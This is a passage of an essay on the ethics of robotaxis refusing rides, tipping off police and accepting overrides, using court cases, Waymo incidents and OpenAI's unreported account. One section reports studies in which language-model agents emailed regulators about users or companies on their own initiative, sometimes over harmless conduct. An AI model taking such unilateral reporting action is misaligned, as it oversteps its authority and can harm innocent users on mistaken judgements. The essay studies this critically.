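A refusal to drive to one address comes fairly close to this standard. The man in the restraining order case can still go to work, to the shops or to his mother's. Closing his account would block all those trips as well, and locking him in the car would be worse still. Hooker allows some overkill when the person has implicitly consented to it. A householder may tie up a burglar who would do the same to him if their roles were reversed. An operator could argue that most passengers would want it to refuse a stranger who had threatened them, but they seem unlikely to agree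 to refusals based on flags that are wrong more than 99 per cent of the time.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, put the test for autonomy into logic. They treat a decision as an *action plan*, which says that a person will do something if certain reasons apply. Let *C*₁ and *A*₁ be agent *a*'s reasons and action, and *C*₂ and *A*₂ another person's. The two plans are consistent if

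◇ₐ*P*(*A*₁ ∧ *A*₂) ∨ ¬□ₐ*P*(*C*₁ ∧ *C*₂)

*P* means that something is physically possible, ◇ₐ that *a* can rationally believe it, and □ₐ that rationality requires *a* to believe it. So the plans are consistent if *a* can rationally believe either that both actions could happen or that the two sets of reasons could never apply together. If *a* can rationally believe neither, and the other person's plan is ethical, *a* violates that person's autonomy unless that person has given informed consent.

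In their example, a pedestrian plans to cross the road to catch a bus if no car is coming. A bystander sees a car the pedestrian has missed and pulls him back. The two actions conflict, but the bystander acts because a car is coming, and the pedestrian's plan applies only if one isn't. Their reasons can't both hold, so the bystander has respected the pedestrian's autonomy. A man who has forgotten that a court order bars him from his old address is in much the same position. He plans to go there if nothing forbids it, and the car refuses to take him because the order does. If he knows about the order and means to frighten the woman who lives there, his plan is unethical and the principle doesn't protect it.

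The result is different if the car refuses to take an innocent man to collect his daughter because the software mistakenly flags his trip as suspicious. Both sets of reasons can apply at once, so the refusal violates his autonomy if it makes his plan impossible. The two plans may still be consistent if he can easily take a bus, but not if it is three in the morning in a suburb without buses.

Hooker adds a principle of joint autonomy, which considers everyone's plans together, to cover cases where a person knows that he will hurt somebody but not whom. Hooker's example is someone who throws a bomb into a crowd. A company that refused all 10,009 flagged passengers in the earlier example would be in a similar position, on a much smaller scale. It could argue that it couldn't have known that this particular man was innocent, but it would know that about 10,000 of the passengers were.

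Kim and colleagues would accept interference if passengers had given informed consent to the risk of it. Terms of service that tell riders the software may refuse them by mistake, and roughly how often, would do more to meet this condition than terms that only state a general right to end the service.

Hooker's view also sets no threshold for how serious the wrong must be. If a car knew its passenger was going to meet a lover behind his wife's back, it could refuse him without violating his autonomy, provided that his plan was unethical. Hooker could still object to the refusal, since he says that coercion which respects autonomy may be wrong for other reasons. But almost everybody would say that the man's freedom to run his own life was also at stake. It seems better to say that a passenger planning an assault is acting autonomously but has no right to carry out his plan. That supports the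 same refusal in the spoken threat case without giving a taxi company the authority to refuse passengers because they are having an affair.

### Laws that nobody can break

Most laws threaten punishment but leave people able to break them. A car that won't drive to a forbidden address is meant to prevent the offence. Christina Mulligan, in *Perfect Enforcement of Law* (2008), and Michael Rich, in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), examine this use of technology. One of Rich's examples is a car that detects alcohol and won't start for a drunk driver.

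The argument against perfect enforcement is that some laws are bad, and even good laws sometimes produce bad results. If technology makes an offence impossible, people can no longer break the law to protest against it, to make a sensible exception or to get a court to review it.

Transport has often mattered to civil disobedience. When black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, boycotted the city's segregated buses in December 1955, black taxi drivers carried them for ten cents, the price of a bus ride. The city then ordered police to enforce a minimum taxi fare of 45 cents, which self-driving taxis programmed with the city's fare rules would have charged from the start of the boycott.

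Justified exceptions are more common. In the restraining order case, suppose the man's young daughter phones him from the house because her mother has collapsed. He should call an ambulance, but he may also be the nearest adult, and few judges would want to punish him for going. A human driver could hear the story and decide. The car that stopped for five friends on Halloween is a smaller example. A taxi driver might have let the fifth friend squeeze in for two streets, and InsideEVs calls the change a shift "from driver discretion to algorithmic determinism".

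People also break laws to test them. In September 2021 Alan Braid, a doctor in San Antonio, Texas, wrote in *The Washington Post* that he had performed an abortion prohibited by a new state law. He expected somebody to sue him, which would force a court to consider whether the law was valid. A state judge dismissed one of the resulting suits in 2022 because the man who brought it had no connection with the abortion. If a car had refused to take Braid's patient to the clinic, there might have been no case.

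Defenders of refusal can reply that people don't need room to commit serious violence. Civil disobedience is normally public and non-violent, and the person who commits it often accepts the penalty. A man can protest against the law on assault without beating up his former wife, and no court needs a test case to decide whether that beating is illegal. The law does allow some violence, such as self-defence, but these exceptions rarely involve taking a taxi to the other person's house.

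This reply is convincing for violence, but it only defends a system that refuses trips for that reason alone. An operator that can refuse trips can also do so over shoplifting, unpaid fines or a protest without a permit, where the argument against perfect enforcement is much stronger. In the getaway case, making a theft of shorts impossible would bring little benefit, and building the means to do it would carry some risk.

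Refusing a ride is also far from perfect enforcement as long as the passenger can walk or call another taxi. It would come much closer if every company used the same list. Letting a person overrule the car would help, at least with the exceptions.

### The duty to carry everyone

Businesses that carry the public have long had less freedom than others to choose their customers. Under the common law of England and the United States, a common carrier, which offers to carry anyone who pays, may not turn people away without a reasonable ground. Regulators impose similar duties on taxis. In New York City, a taxi driver may not refuse to take a passenger to any destination in the city without a justifiable reason, such as the passenger being drunk or disorderly.

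New York has such a rule because drivers used their discretion badly. In 1999 the actor Danny Glover, who is black, complained that several taxis in Manhattan had refused to stop for him, and the city began a campaign against refusals soon afterwards. Drivers who pass someone by because they expect trouble are refusing that person for a guessed purpose, usually on very poor evidence.

Waymo's terms give it much more freedom to refuse passengers. The company reserves the right to suspend or end a customer's use of the service "without notice and in our sole discretion", as quoted by Blaze Media. A clause like this doesn't override discrimination law, but it also doesn't list acceptable reasons for refusal that a rejected passenger could cite in an appeal. How far the older duties bind a robotaxi company may also depend on the state and the company's permit.

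A dispute at Minneapolis–St Paul airport shows what can happen when drivers refuse passengers on moral grounds. Many of the taxi drivers there were Somali Muslims, and some refused passengers who were visibly carrying alcohol, often in duty-free bags, because they believed their religion forbade them to transport it. In 2006 the airport considered giving these drivers a different roof light, so that staff could direct passengers with alcohol to other taxis, but it dropped the idea after public protests. In 2007 it decided that a driver who refused such a passenger would lose his airport licence for 30 days, and for two years if he did it again.

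The drivers' reasoning had the same form as the complicity argument. They knew about the alcohol because the bottles were in plain view, they thought that carrying it was wrong, and they didn't want to help. But the passengers had not agreed to live by the drivers' rules, and they needed to get home. This counts against refusing rides because of moral views that the public doesn't share. It counts less against refusing to help with an assault, which practically everyone condemns.

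A robotaxi company has a weaker claim to refuse passengers than those drivers did, because the airport was asking the drivers to act against their consciences and a car has none. The employees who write the car's rules may have moral objections to some trips, but they don't have to drive the passengers themselves. A company that turns away lawful customers therefore needs a justification that those customers could be expected to accept.

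### Who gets flagged by mistake

Software may also make more mistakes with some groups than with others. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with black and white Americans. On average, the systems got 35 per cent of words wrong for black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. In the spoken threat case, a system that mishears one group more often is likely to wrongly flag more of that group's speech as threats. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since 2020, so the figures are probably out of date, but an operator that listened for threats would need to show that the gap had closed.

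A modest difference in error rates can give one group of customers a disproportionate share of the false flags. Suppose a company gives 10 million rides and one group takes a million of them. If the software wrongly flags 0.3 per cent of that group's rides and 0.1 per cent of everyone else's, the group gets about 3,000 false flags and everyone else gets about 9,000. The group takes 10 per cent of the rides but gets 25 per cent of the false flags. These figures are invented, but the same calculation works for any group.

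Age checks already flag some adults because they look young. Nicholas Fleischhauer, a 35-year-old machine learning engineer in San Francisco, was about five minutes into a ride when the car connected him to a Waymo employee who wanted to verify his age. *Waymo Is Trying to Crack Down on Solo Kids in Driverless Cars* reports that he blamed his wet, messy hair and his backpack, and that other young-looking adults have had similar calls. The woman in the earlier case only had to say that she was over 18 and held the account, according to Motor1. Each check is a minor inconvenience, but people who look young will face them repeatedly. Errors may also differ by sex. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six age-estimation programs in 2024, it found that errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's.

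The best reply to these objections is that human drivers are biased too. For *Racial and Gender Discrimination in Transportation Network Companies* (2016), Ge, Knittel and colleagues had research assistants order rides in Boston under different names. Uber drivers cancelled more than twice as often when the passenger's name sounded African American as when it sounded white. A driverless car that accepts every lawful trip would end this kind of discrimination. Even a car that sometimes refuses might treat people more equally than those drivers did. An auditor can also repeat the same test on software thousands of times, which is impossible with a taxi driver.

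Waymo may not know how its flags affect different groups, because it asks about ethnicity only in optional surveys and research panels. Asking every passenger would worsen the privacy problem, but an operator could test for unequal treatment with paid testers, as the Boston researchers did. Equal error rates also wouldn't help a passenger who was flagged correctly under an unfair rule.

### The clinic, and whoever writes the list

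The Texas Heartbeat Act, the law that Braid set out to test, took effect in September 2021. It banned most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy and left enforcement to private citizens. Almost anyone could sue a person who performed such an abortion or knowingly did something that aided it, and could collect at least $10,000. A driver who took a patient to a clinic could be sued even if he didn't know that her abortion would break the law.

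Uber and Lyft promised to pay the legal costs of any driver sued for giving such a ride. Lyft added that drivers "are never responsible for monitoring where their riders go or why". Lyft was using the tool view to protect its passengers as well as its drivers. A driver who doesn't know why a woman is going to a medical building has hardly knowingly helped her with what she does there.

An operator would find it harder to say that it hadn't known the purpose of a trip if its car's software had concluded that the passenger was probably on her way to have an abortion. Lin asked whether being able to know about a harm creates a duty to prevent it. In this case, knowing would instead create a legal risk for the company, and the easiest way to avoid that risk would be to refuse the ride. This passenger would be safest in a car that doesn't try to infer why she is travelling.

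In June 2022 the U.S. Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and many states banned it almost completely. More patients then had to travel, as the woman in the clinic case does. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who voted with the majority, wrote separately that a state may not bar its residents from going to another state for an abortion, because of the constitutional right to interstate travel. He was writing only for himself, but in March 2025 a federal judge in Alabama reached a similar conclusion, ruling that the state couldn't prosecute people who help patients travel.

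Other governments have targeted the people who provide the transport. In 2023 Idaho made it a crime to help a minor get an abortion by "recruiting, harboring, or transporting" her, intending to hide the abortion from her parents. In December 2024 a federal appeals court blocked the part about recruiting but let Idaho enforce the rest. Lubbock County, Texas, passed an ordinance in 2023 that lets private citizens sue anyone who uses the county's roads to take a woman to get an abortion.

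An adult who orders a robotaxi across the state line is probably within her rights, but the company might still worry about being sued. A state that can't lawfully stop her at the border could get much the same result by making the company afraid to take her. The constitutional right to travel limits governments and doesn't oblige a private company to carry her. If she is 16 and has a teen account, the trip might be prevented even without a refusal, because Waymo may share the account's live and past trips, including location, with the parent who set it up.

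The software that protects the woman in the restraining order case could also block the clinic, without any change to the code, if a legislature supplied the list of addresses instead of a family court. An authoritarian government could add an opposition party's meeting place, and an employer that pays for its workers' rides could add a union office. More sophisticated software wouldn't solve this, because someone would still have to decide which purposes are wrong.

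People with very different politics have reason to worry about this, because a car that turns away a lawful gun owner could also turn away a patient. Townhall's *This Waymo Incident Shows How Quickly Self-Driving Cars Could Become Rolling Surveillance* (2026) quotes Colion Noir, a lawyer and gun-rights advocate, on the two minors whom police arrested with a rifle in a Waymo. Noir thinks they were probably up to no good, but it bothers him that Waymo acted on its own terms of service and not on California's gun law. He asks what the car would do with a man who lawfully carries a pistol on his hip.

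A restraining order names one person and one protected party. A judge has considered the case, and the person named can challenge the order or wait for it to expire. A list of clinics, by contrast, applies to everyone, including a clinic's receptionist, and nobody has examined why any particular passenger is going. A company could therefore reject lists of forbidden places and accept only court orders that restrict a named person to protect someone specific from harm.

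That rule would exclude most of the lists that passengers have reason to fear, but it would not prevent every misuse of a court. In 2024 a Texas man asked a state court to let him investigate an abortion that his former partner had travelled out of state to get. If a court ordered such a woman to stay away from a clinic to protect the fetus, the company would have to decide whether its rule was meant to prevent that kind of harm.

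## Alerting the police

A robotaxi company that wrongly refuses a passenger can apologise and send another car. If it wrongly reports him to the police, officers decide what happens next, and they may stop the car with guns drawn, search him or arrest him. The company can tell the police it made a mistake, but that won't undo a search or an injury.

Avoiding complicity is a reason to refuse a ride, but not to alert the police. The normal reason to alert them is that somebody is still in danger and the police could get there in time. Both may well be true in the spoken threat case. In the getaway case, the theft is over and nobody is in danger, so detectives can ask for the records the next day.

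The outcome of a call to the police can depend heavily on what the caller says and how much of it reaches the officers. In November 2014 a man in Cleveland, Ohio, called 911 about someone pointing a pistol at people in a park. He said the gun was probably fake and the person holding it was probably a juvenile. The call-taker passed on neither remark. About two seconds after arriving, an officer shot 12-year-old Tamir Rice, who had a replica gun, and the boy died the next day.

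### Warrants, ambulances and tips

The police often contact operators first. Detectives may want to know who took a ride, or what the car's cameras recorded. Waymo's co-CEO, Tekedra Mawakana, has said that the company will challenge, limit or reject requests for footage made without a valid legal process such as a warrant, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You're Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant*. Motor1 cites a Guardian report that Waymo had received at least nine search warrants for footage. The number may be much higher, because Waymo doesn't disclose how often it hands over video. Michigan Public reports that Google received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in over 80 per cent of cases, but those figures cover all of Google's services.

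A warrant protects passengers because the police have to convince a judge that they have good grounds and say what they are looking for. But getting one takes time, and in the yoga studio case, Waymo no longer had the interior video when the warrant arrived. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) claims that most hit-and-runs involving Waymos in the Phoenix area go unsolved, and that officers repeatedly ask for video that never arrives. The article is unsigned and comes from a local news site, so its claims need confirming. An operator could avoid much of this trouble by saving a recording as soon as the police ask for it and releasing it only when they produce a warrant.

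Whether a warrant leads to a just result also depends on the law it enforces. In the clinic case, a judge in the state that penalises the treatment might properly approve a request for the patient's ride history. In 2022, California passed a law barring communications companies based there from giving police in other states records about abortions that are legal in California. It is less clear whether that law would cover a taxi company's records.

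Calling an ambulance is easier to justify, because the operator is trying to help the person it reports. A passenger who won't wake up would almost certainly agree to the call if anyone could ask him. New car models approved in the European Union since 2018 have a system called eCall, which automatically dials the emergency number when sensors detect a serious crash. Waymo's riders can call 911 from the app, and Waymo says that doing so also alerts its support team, who may then call into the car. If the passenger is merely drunk, as in the intoxicated rider case, the employee should ask for medical help and make clear that she isn't reporting a crime.

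A tip is a report of suspected wrongdoing that the operator makes on its own initiative. Waymo's privacy policy allows for tips, since it lets the company disclose personal information to protect the safety of "Waymo, our customers, or others" where the law requires or permits it. A company can therefore require a warrant before giving the police a video but still describe the video to them over the phone. Something similar happened in San Mateo, where a Waymo representative told officers what the boys in the car were doing and the police later requested the footage as evidence.

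American constitutional limits on searches apply to the government and not to a company acting on its own, so they normally don't cover a company's voluntary tip to the police. They may apply if the government is behind the company's monitoring. In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court applied them to drug tests that private railways gave their workers, because federal rules required some of the tests and encouraged others. A law ordering robotaxi companies to watch passengers for signs of crime could make that monitoring subject to the same limits.

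### A toy gun and a loaded rifle

Waymo has given police at least one correct tip about a gun and one mistaken one. The mistaken tip came in San Mateo in July 2026, when its representative described a black firearm that the passengers were raising, lowering, passing back and forth and hiding from passers-by, according to KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026). Staff had also seen it recoil. About half a dozen officers surrounded the car, with their guns drawn according to Mehta's *When Your Self-driving Cab Calls the Cops on You*, and found a toy that shoots soft, water-filled beads, along with an open container of alcohol.

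Two months later, Waymo reported a rifle in San Francisco, and it was real and loaded. Police took the passengers, a boy and a girl, to a juvenile hall, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders who had 'ghost gun'* (2026).

Two incidents can't establish an error rate, particularly since tips that come to nothing rarely make the news. The San Mateo mistake was also understandable. Police spokesperson Jeanine Luna said that young people paint toy guns black and that untrained people mistake them for real ones. Even after officers found the toy, police said the boys might be charged, depending on what the cabin video showed. A mistaken report of a serious crime had exposed them to prosecution for lesser ones, such as underage drinking, that would be unlikely to bring out half a dozen officers.

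### What the law asks of therapists and bystanders

The best-known duty to act on a threat comes from a murder in California. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly, thought he seemed rational, and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

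Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect that person. The duty also applies if the therapist should have determined this by the standards of the profession. Reasonable care might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

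The American Psychiatric Association had objected that therapists can't reliably predict violence. The court replied that it required only reasonable care, and that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. Unnecessary warnings are easier to accept from a therapist, who may warn someone a few times in a career, than from software that wrongly flags 10,000 people in 10 million trips.

A dissenting judge, William Clark, feared that patients would stop confiding in their therapists and that violence would increase. The economist Griffin Edwards later found some support for this, estimating in 2014 that state laws imposing a mandatory duty had raised homicides by about 5 per cent. But many things affect homicide rates, so a single estimate can't settle the matter.

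California has since narrowed the duty. A therapist is now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, and can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. The California Supreme Court had already moved in this direction in 1980, in a case about a youth who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood and killed one within a day of his release from county custody. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because he had not threatened anyone identifiable.

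Bystanders have no comparable duty in most of the United States. Someone who overhears two men planning a robbery may call the police, but usually commits no offence by going home and saying nothing. The federal crime of misprision covers people who actively conceal a felony after it has happened, so it doesn't cover silence about a plan. Britain, by contrast, makes it an offence to withhold information that one knows might help to prevent an act of terrorism. Germany punishes people who have credible knowledge of certain planned crimes, including murder and robbery, and don't report them while there is still time to prevent them.

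### Therapist, telephone company or taxi driver

The therapist's duty in *Tarasoff* depends on a special relationship with the patient. American law also recognises such a relationship between a common carrier, such as a robotaxi operator, and its passengers. But the carrier's duty is mainly to protect passengers during the journey, and it doesn't obviously extend to the people they visit afterwards. Alessandro Acquisti told Michigan Public that laws on duties to report, and even to protect, already exist for carriers such as Waymo. He worries that companies could use these duties as a pretext for collecting identifiable data indiscriminately.

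The comparison is poor in other ways. A therapist is trained to assess patients and may have spent months with this one, while a Waymo employee has a few minutes of video. Clark's worry about silence also applies less in a taxi, because a passenger who keeps his thoughts to himself doesn't miss out on treatment. But the operator knows where the man is going and when he will get there, which a therapist usually doesn't.

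A telephone company generally may not listen to the conversations it carries. Federal law allows but doesn't require it to disclose the contents of a communication to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious injury. This is a good model for cabin microphones. It supports leaving them off and allowing an employee who hears a threat during a support call to act on it. The comparison is limited, though, because a self-driving car could also take the passenger to the person he has threatened.

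The closest comparison to a self-driving car is a taxi driver, who takes the passenger to the address and sometimes hears why. He generally has no legal duty to report it. A driver may have to decide whether to call the police only once in his life, and he can go by the passenger's tone and his own experience. A self-driving car operator sets a rule for every ride, so it has to consider how often that rule will send the police after the wrong person.

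### The ChatGPT account that OpenAI did not report

Companies that run AI chatbots have already faced this problem. According to DW, on 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, had flagged and banned one of her accounts the previous June but had not told the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

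She had described scenarios involving gun violence to the chatbot over several days. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police and management decided against it. The Next Web (2026) adds that employees had recommended a report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for the company's failure to alert the police, and the province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "grossly insufficient".

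In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, writes that an automated system detected the account and that people then reviewed it to decide whether to ban it and whether to refer it to the police. The reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral.

O'Leary says that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because someone may pose an imminent risk without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred this account. According to the letter, it began revising them several months earlier, so apparently before the shooting, with advice from specialists, including law enforcement experts. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases. O'Leary also promises the Canadian police a direct point of contact.

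This case shows how different refusing someone service can be from reporting them to the police. OpenAI refused the user service and thought that was enough, but she opened a second account, which the company discovered only after the police had published her name. A passenger banned by a robotaxi company could also open a second account, using a friend's phone.

It is harder to say whether a report would have prevented the shooting. The local police had already visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, according to Israel National News. A tip about the chats might have led them to act differently, or they might only have added it to their existing file. A reporting threshold is also easy to choose after an attack, when everyone knows which account mattered. O'Leary's letter doesn't estimate how many more people the looser criteria would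 bring to police attention, or how many of them would be harmless.

Robotaxi operators have less need to loosen their criteria in the same way. OpenAI's reviewers had violent writing but no particular place or date. When a passenger threatens the person he is on his way to see, the operator knows the address and arrival time from the booking. It can therefore require a specific threat before alerting police and still catch many of the cases where they could help. The operator also has much less time to decide, because a ride may last 20 minutes, while OpenAI's staff could debate at length.

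### Language models that report their users

In those events, people decided whether to contact the police. A language-model agent, a chatbot with access to tools such as email, can make a report without asking anyone. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the model's safety report, describes a test in which the model worked for a fictional drug company and had instructions to act boldly in service of its values. When it found evidence of falsified clinical trial data, it emailed federal regulators. The system card says the model would often take such steps if it had the tools, saw serious wrongdoing and had instructions to take initiative, and warns that this could misfire if a user gives the model incomplete or misleading information.

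Later research found the behaviour in other companies' models too. Agrawal and colleagues, in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), put models into staged cases of misconduct and found that how often they reported it varied widely between model families. Telling a model to act morally raised the rate substantially. A more complex task lowered the rate, and so did more tools and a detailed workflow, which made it easier for the model to do something other than report.

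Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 with Petri, its tool for auditing models. Some models tried to report a company even when its supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggested that the models might be responding to the pattern of the story more than to any harm. Such a model could easily misjudge a passenger rehearsing a part in a crime drama.

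Both Anthropic and OpenAI have told their models not to make such reports on their own. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 accepts that unauthorised whistleblowing could in principle be right once the model has exhausted other options. But it asks Claude to basically rule it out for now, because Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough, mistakes could be serious, and society has no arrangements for dealing with reports from AI. OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, says that a model must not take it upon itself to enforce law or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example.

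These experiments used fictional companies and invented documents, so they can't show how often a model would report a real passenger. In most of them the model was also informing on the organisation that had deployed it, whereas a robotaxi assistant would be informing on a customer, perhaps with the operator's approval. But the instructions mattered a lot in these experiments, so an operator that gave an assistant a phone line and told it to protect the public might get police calls that no manager had planned. It is safer to let the assistant contact an employee and give it no way to call 911 about a suspected crime.

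### The father whom Google reported

An employee's review is not a complete safeguard, as the case of a San Francisco father shows. Kashmir Hill reported it in *The New York Times* in August 2022, identifying him only by his first name, Mark. In February 2021 his toddler's penis was swollen and painful. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, and Mark took them on his phone, which automatically copied them to his Google account. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered.

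Two days after Mark took the photographs, Google disabled his account. Its software had flagged them as child sexual abuse, a human reviewer had agreed, and Google had reported him. American law requires online companies to report apparent abuse material they find, but doesn't require them to search for it. Google later told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures.

The San Francisco police got warrants for everything in Mark's Google account, including his searches, location history, messages and photographs. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but had trouble telling Mark, because Google had cut off his phone number and email address. Mark learnt of the investigation from a letter that December. He appealed again with the police report, but Google still refused to restore the account. He had lost years of email, his contacts and the pictures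 of his son's first years. He decided against suing because a lawyer would have cost about $7,000.

The reviewer had the same pictures as the software but didn't know that a nurse had asked for them. Mark could have explained this in a few minutes' conversation. Google also kept its penalty in place after the police cleared him. An operator that closes a passenger's account when it reports him should reopen it once the police find that he did nothing wrong, unless it has another good reason to keep him out.

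### Who should decide to call

The car's software, an employee or a court could decide whether to pass on information about a passenger. Which of them decides should depend mostly on how urgent the danger is. If the crime is over, as in the getaway case, a judge has time to consider a warrant. If somebody may get hurt within minutes, a judge would take too long, so an employee has to decide.

Software should only alert an employee to a suspected crime, and the employee should decide whether to call the police. Software makes too many mistakes to send armed officers to people by itself, and it can't answer a dispatcher's questions. The employee needs training, direct access to what the passenger said or did, and permission to call 911 without waiting for a manager, because the ride may end before anyone else can approve the call. A private car with no support staff has nobody to make this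 decision, which is a strong reason for it not to report its passengers for suspected crimes at all.

California's rule for therapists is a sensible starting point for deciding when to call the police. The employee would need evidence of a serious threat of physical violence against an identifiable person or place, and reason to think that the passenger could carry it out soon. Under the invented figures used earlier, calling the police over an ordinary video flag did far more harm than good, but a call was justified when a passenger named his victim and explained his plan. A visible gun with no spoken threat is a harder case. Firing out of a moving car meets the standard, but lawfully carrying a pistol on the hip doesn't, even if it breaks the company's rules. The company can deal with that by ending the ride.

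The restraining order case may not call for the police. If the man asks for the address and the car refuses, nobody knows whether he plans to get there another way or just forgot that the order was still in force. The operator could warn the woman instead, which nobody did for Tatiana Tarasoff. When she files the order with the company, she could choose whether it should message her, call the police or do neither. She knows better than any employee how dangerous he is. A needless message might frighten her, but it wouldn't send officers after anyone.

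The employee should also tell the dispatcher what she saw and how sure she is. In San Mateo, that might have meant reporting that two boys who looked about 15 were firing something that looked like a gun but might be a toy. The dispatcher then has to pass those doubts on, as Tamir Rice's death shows.

### Whether the passenger is told

The boys in San Mateo did not know that the police were coming. *Don't Get Too Rowdy In A Waymo, Kids* (Stumpf) reports that Luna said Waymo "used a ruse" and told them the car was having trouble so that officers could get into position. *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (Ding, 2026) reports that Waymo did not answer when a reporter asked whether it had told the boys it was pulling the car over. Luna stressed that they were not locked in and could have left at any time. That freedom is less reassuring because they were deciding whether to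 stay based on a false story.

Warning passengers that the police are coming has risks, but so does surprising them. A passenger with a loaded rifle who hears the warning might run, shoot or take a hostage. A 15-year-old who thinks the car has merely broken down may still be holding a toy gun when officers arrive and take it for a real one. Where staff can speak to the passengers without putting anyone at greater risk, telling them to put down what they are holding and keep their hands in view may be safer for everyone.

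Lying is worse than keeping quiet, because passengers need to believe what the car tells them. After San Mateo, a rider whose car stops and announces a fault has some reason to doubt it. If the fault is real, perhaps a fire, her hesitation could be dangerous. An employee who can't safely give the reason for a stop could say only that the car is pulling over.

After calling the police, the operator seldom has a good reason to keep the call secret. It should tell the passenger that it called, what it told them and how he can dispute it, unless telling him would endanger someone or a court has ordered the company not to. Otherwise, if an employee mistakes a passenger's umbrella for a rifle and officers pull the passenger out of the taxi, he and the company may never learn of the mistake.

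## Who may override a refusal

A robotaxi will sometimes refuse a trip it should have accepted, and the passenger then needs a way to get that decision changed. An *override* is a decision by a person with authority that makes the car act despite its refusal, or stop despite the passenger's instruction. The passenger might overrule the car, perhaps with a button marked "take me anyway". Remote staff might overrule the car or the passenger, and the police might overrule a passenger who wants to keep going. Someone could consistently support letting passengers force a U-turn but oppose letting police stop cars from a control room.

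### Refusals that a passenger could overrule

Slavkovik and colleagues, who described the taxi that refuses an illegal U-turn, think it irresponsible to always deny people the last word. They classify refusals by the machine's reason and decide for each reason whether the user may overrule the machine. The right-hand column of the table gives an example for a taxi.

| Reason for refusing | May the user overrule it? | Example |
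|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | No | Driving on with a flat battery |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes | Letting him out on a dark roadside |
| Unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No | Driving at a man in the road |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency | Leaving the road |
| Unethical | Yes | Taking him to meet a lover behind his wife's back |
| Antisocial | Yes | Sounding the horn outside a friend's window at midnight |
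| Illegal | Yes | Making a U-turn on an empty street |
| Inefficient | In an emergency | Keeping the next customer waiting |

The researchers would let a user accept a risk to himself, but not a risk to people nearby, who can't consent to it as he can. Whether he may accept damage to the machine depends partly on who owns it, and a robotaxi's passenger doesn't own the car. They would let him overrule moral and legal objections because they regard machines as primarily tools that extend people's will. But he could do so only after a structured dialogue, and he must understand that he is making the machine break a norm and accept liability.

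### Why an assault fits two rows

In the spoken threat case, the trip is unethical, which means the passenger may overrule the refusal, but it also endangers the person at the address, which means he may not. The paper's own example of phishing emails has the same problem. Slavkovik and colleagues class sending them as immoral, which would let the user insist, although the recipients can't consent to being defrauded.

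The order of the checks might determine whether the passenger can override the refusal, because their machine considers safety before norms. But this works only if the safety check covers what the passenger does after he gets out. Otherwise the trip fails only the norms check, and he can insist on going.

A simple fix is to apply the strictest rule whenever a refusal has more than one reason. The passenger could then overrule an objection to his affair but not to an assault. In the restraining order case, a breach is illegal, and the operator doesn't know whether the man also intends violence. The operator should still treat the trip as dangerous to the woman, because the order exists to protect her. If the man thinks the order is out of date, he can ask the court to lift it.

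The strictest rule is harder to apply in the clinic case, because the state that penalises the treatment may count the fetus as someone in danger, and the company would have to decide whether to accept that.

### Running a red light to reach a hospital

When a passenger with a gravely ill companion wants the car to make a U-turn on an empty street, the only objection is that the turn is illegal. According to the table, he may override the car's refusal, but he pays any fine. Running a red light is different because drivers on the other road have a green light and expect the junction to be clear.

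The danger of running a red light varies widely, and the car can measure much of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each minute of delay raises the companion's chance of dying by one percentage point, and that running one light saves 40 seconds. Running it then lowers the chance of death by two-thirds of a percentage point, or about one in 150. If the car stops, finds the junction clear and crosses slowly, the chance of killing somebody might be one in a million, and the override is well worth it. If it crosses a busy junction at full speed with a one in 50 chance of killing somebody, the override does more harm than good. An operator should also require the expected benefit to be well above the expected harm, because the people on the other road never agreed to the risk.

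Passengers who are late for a flight will claim to have an emergency too. If only one claim in 100 were true, the average benefit would fall to one in 15,000, which is still far more than one in a million. But the cars would then run red lights mostly for people who had no emergency. Making passengers accept liability helps deter false claims. A man whose friend is dying will gladly risk a fine, and a company could ask for proof of the hospital visit afterwards and charge passengers who have none.

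### What accepting liability can't do

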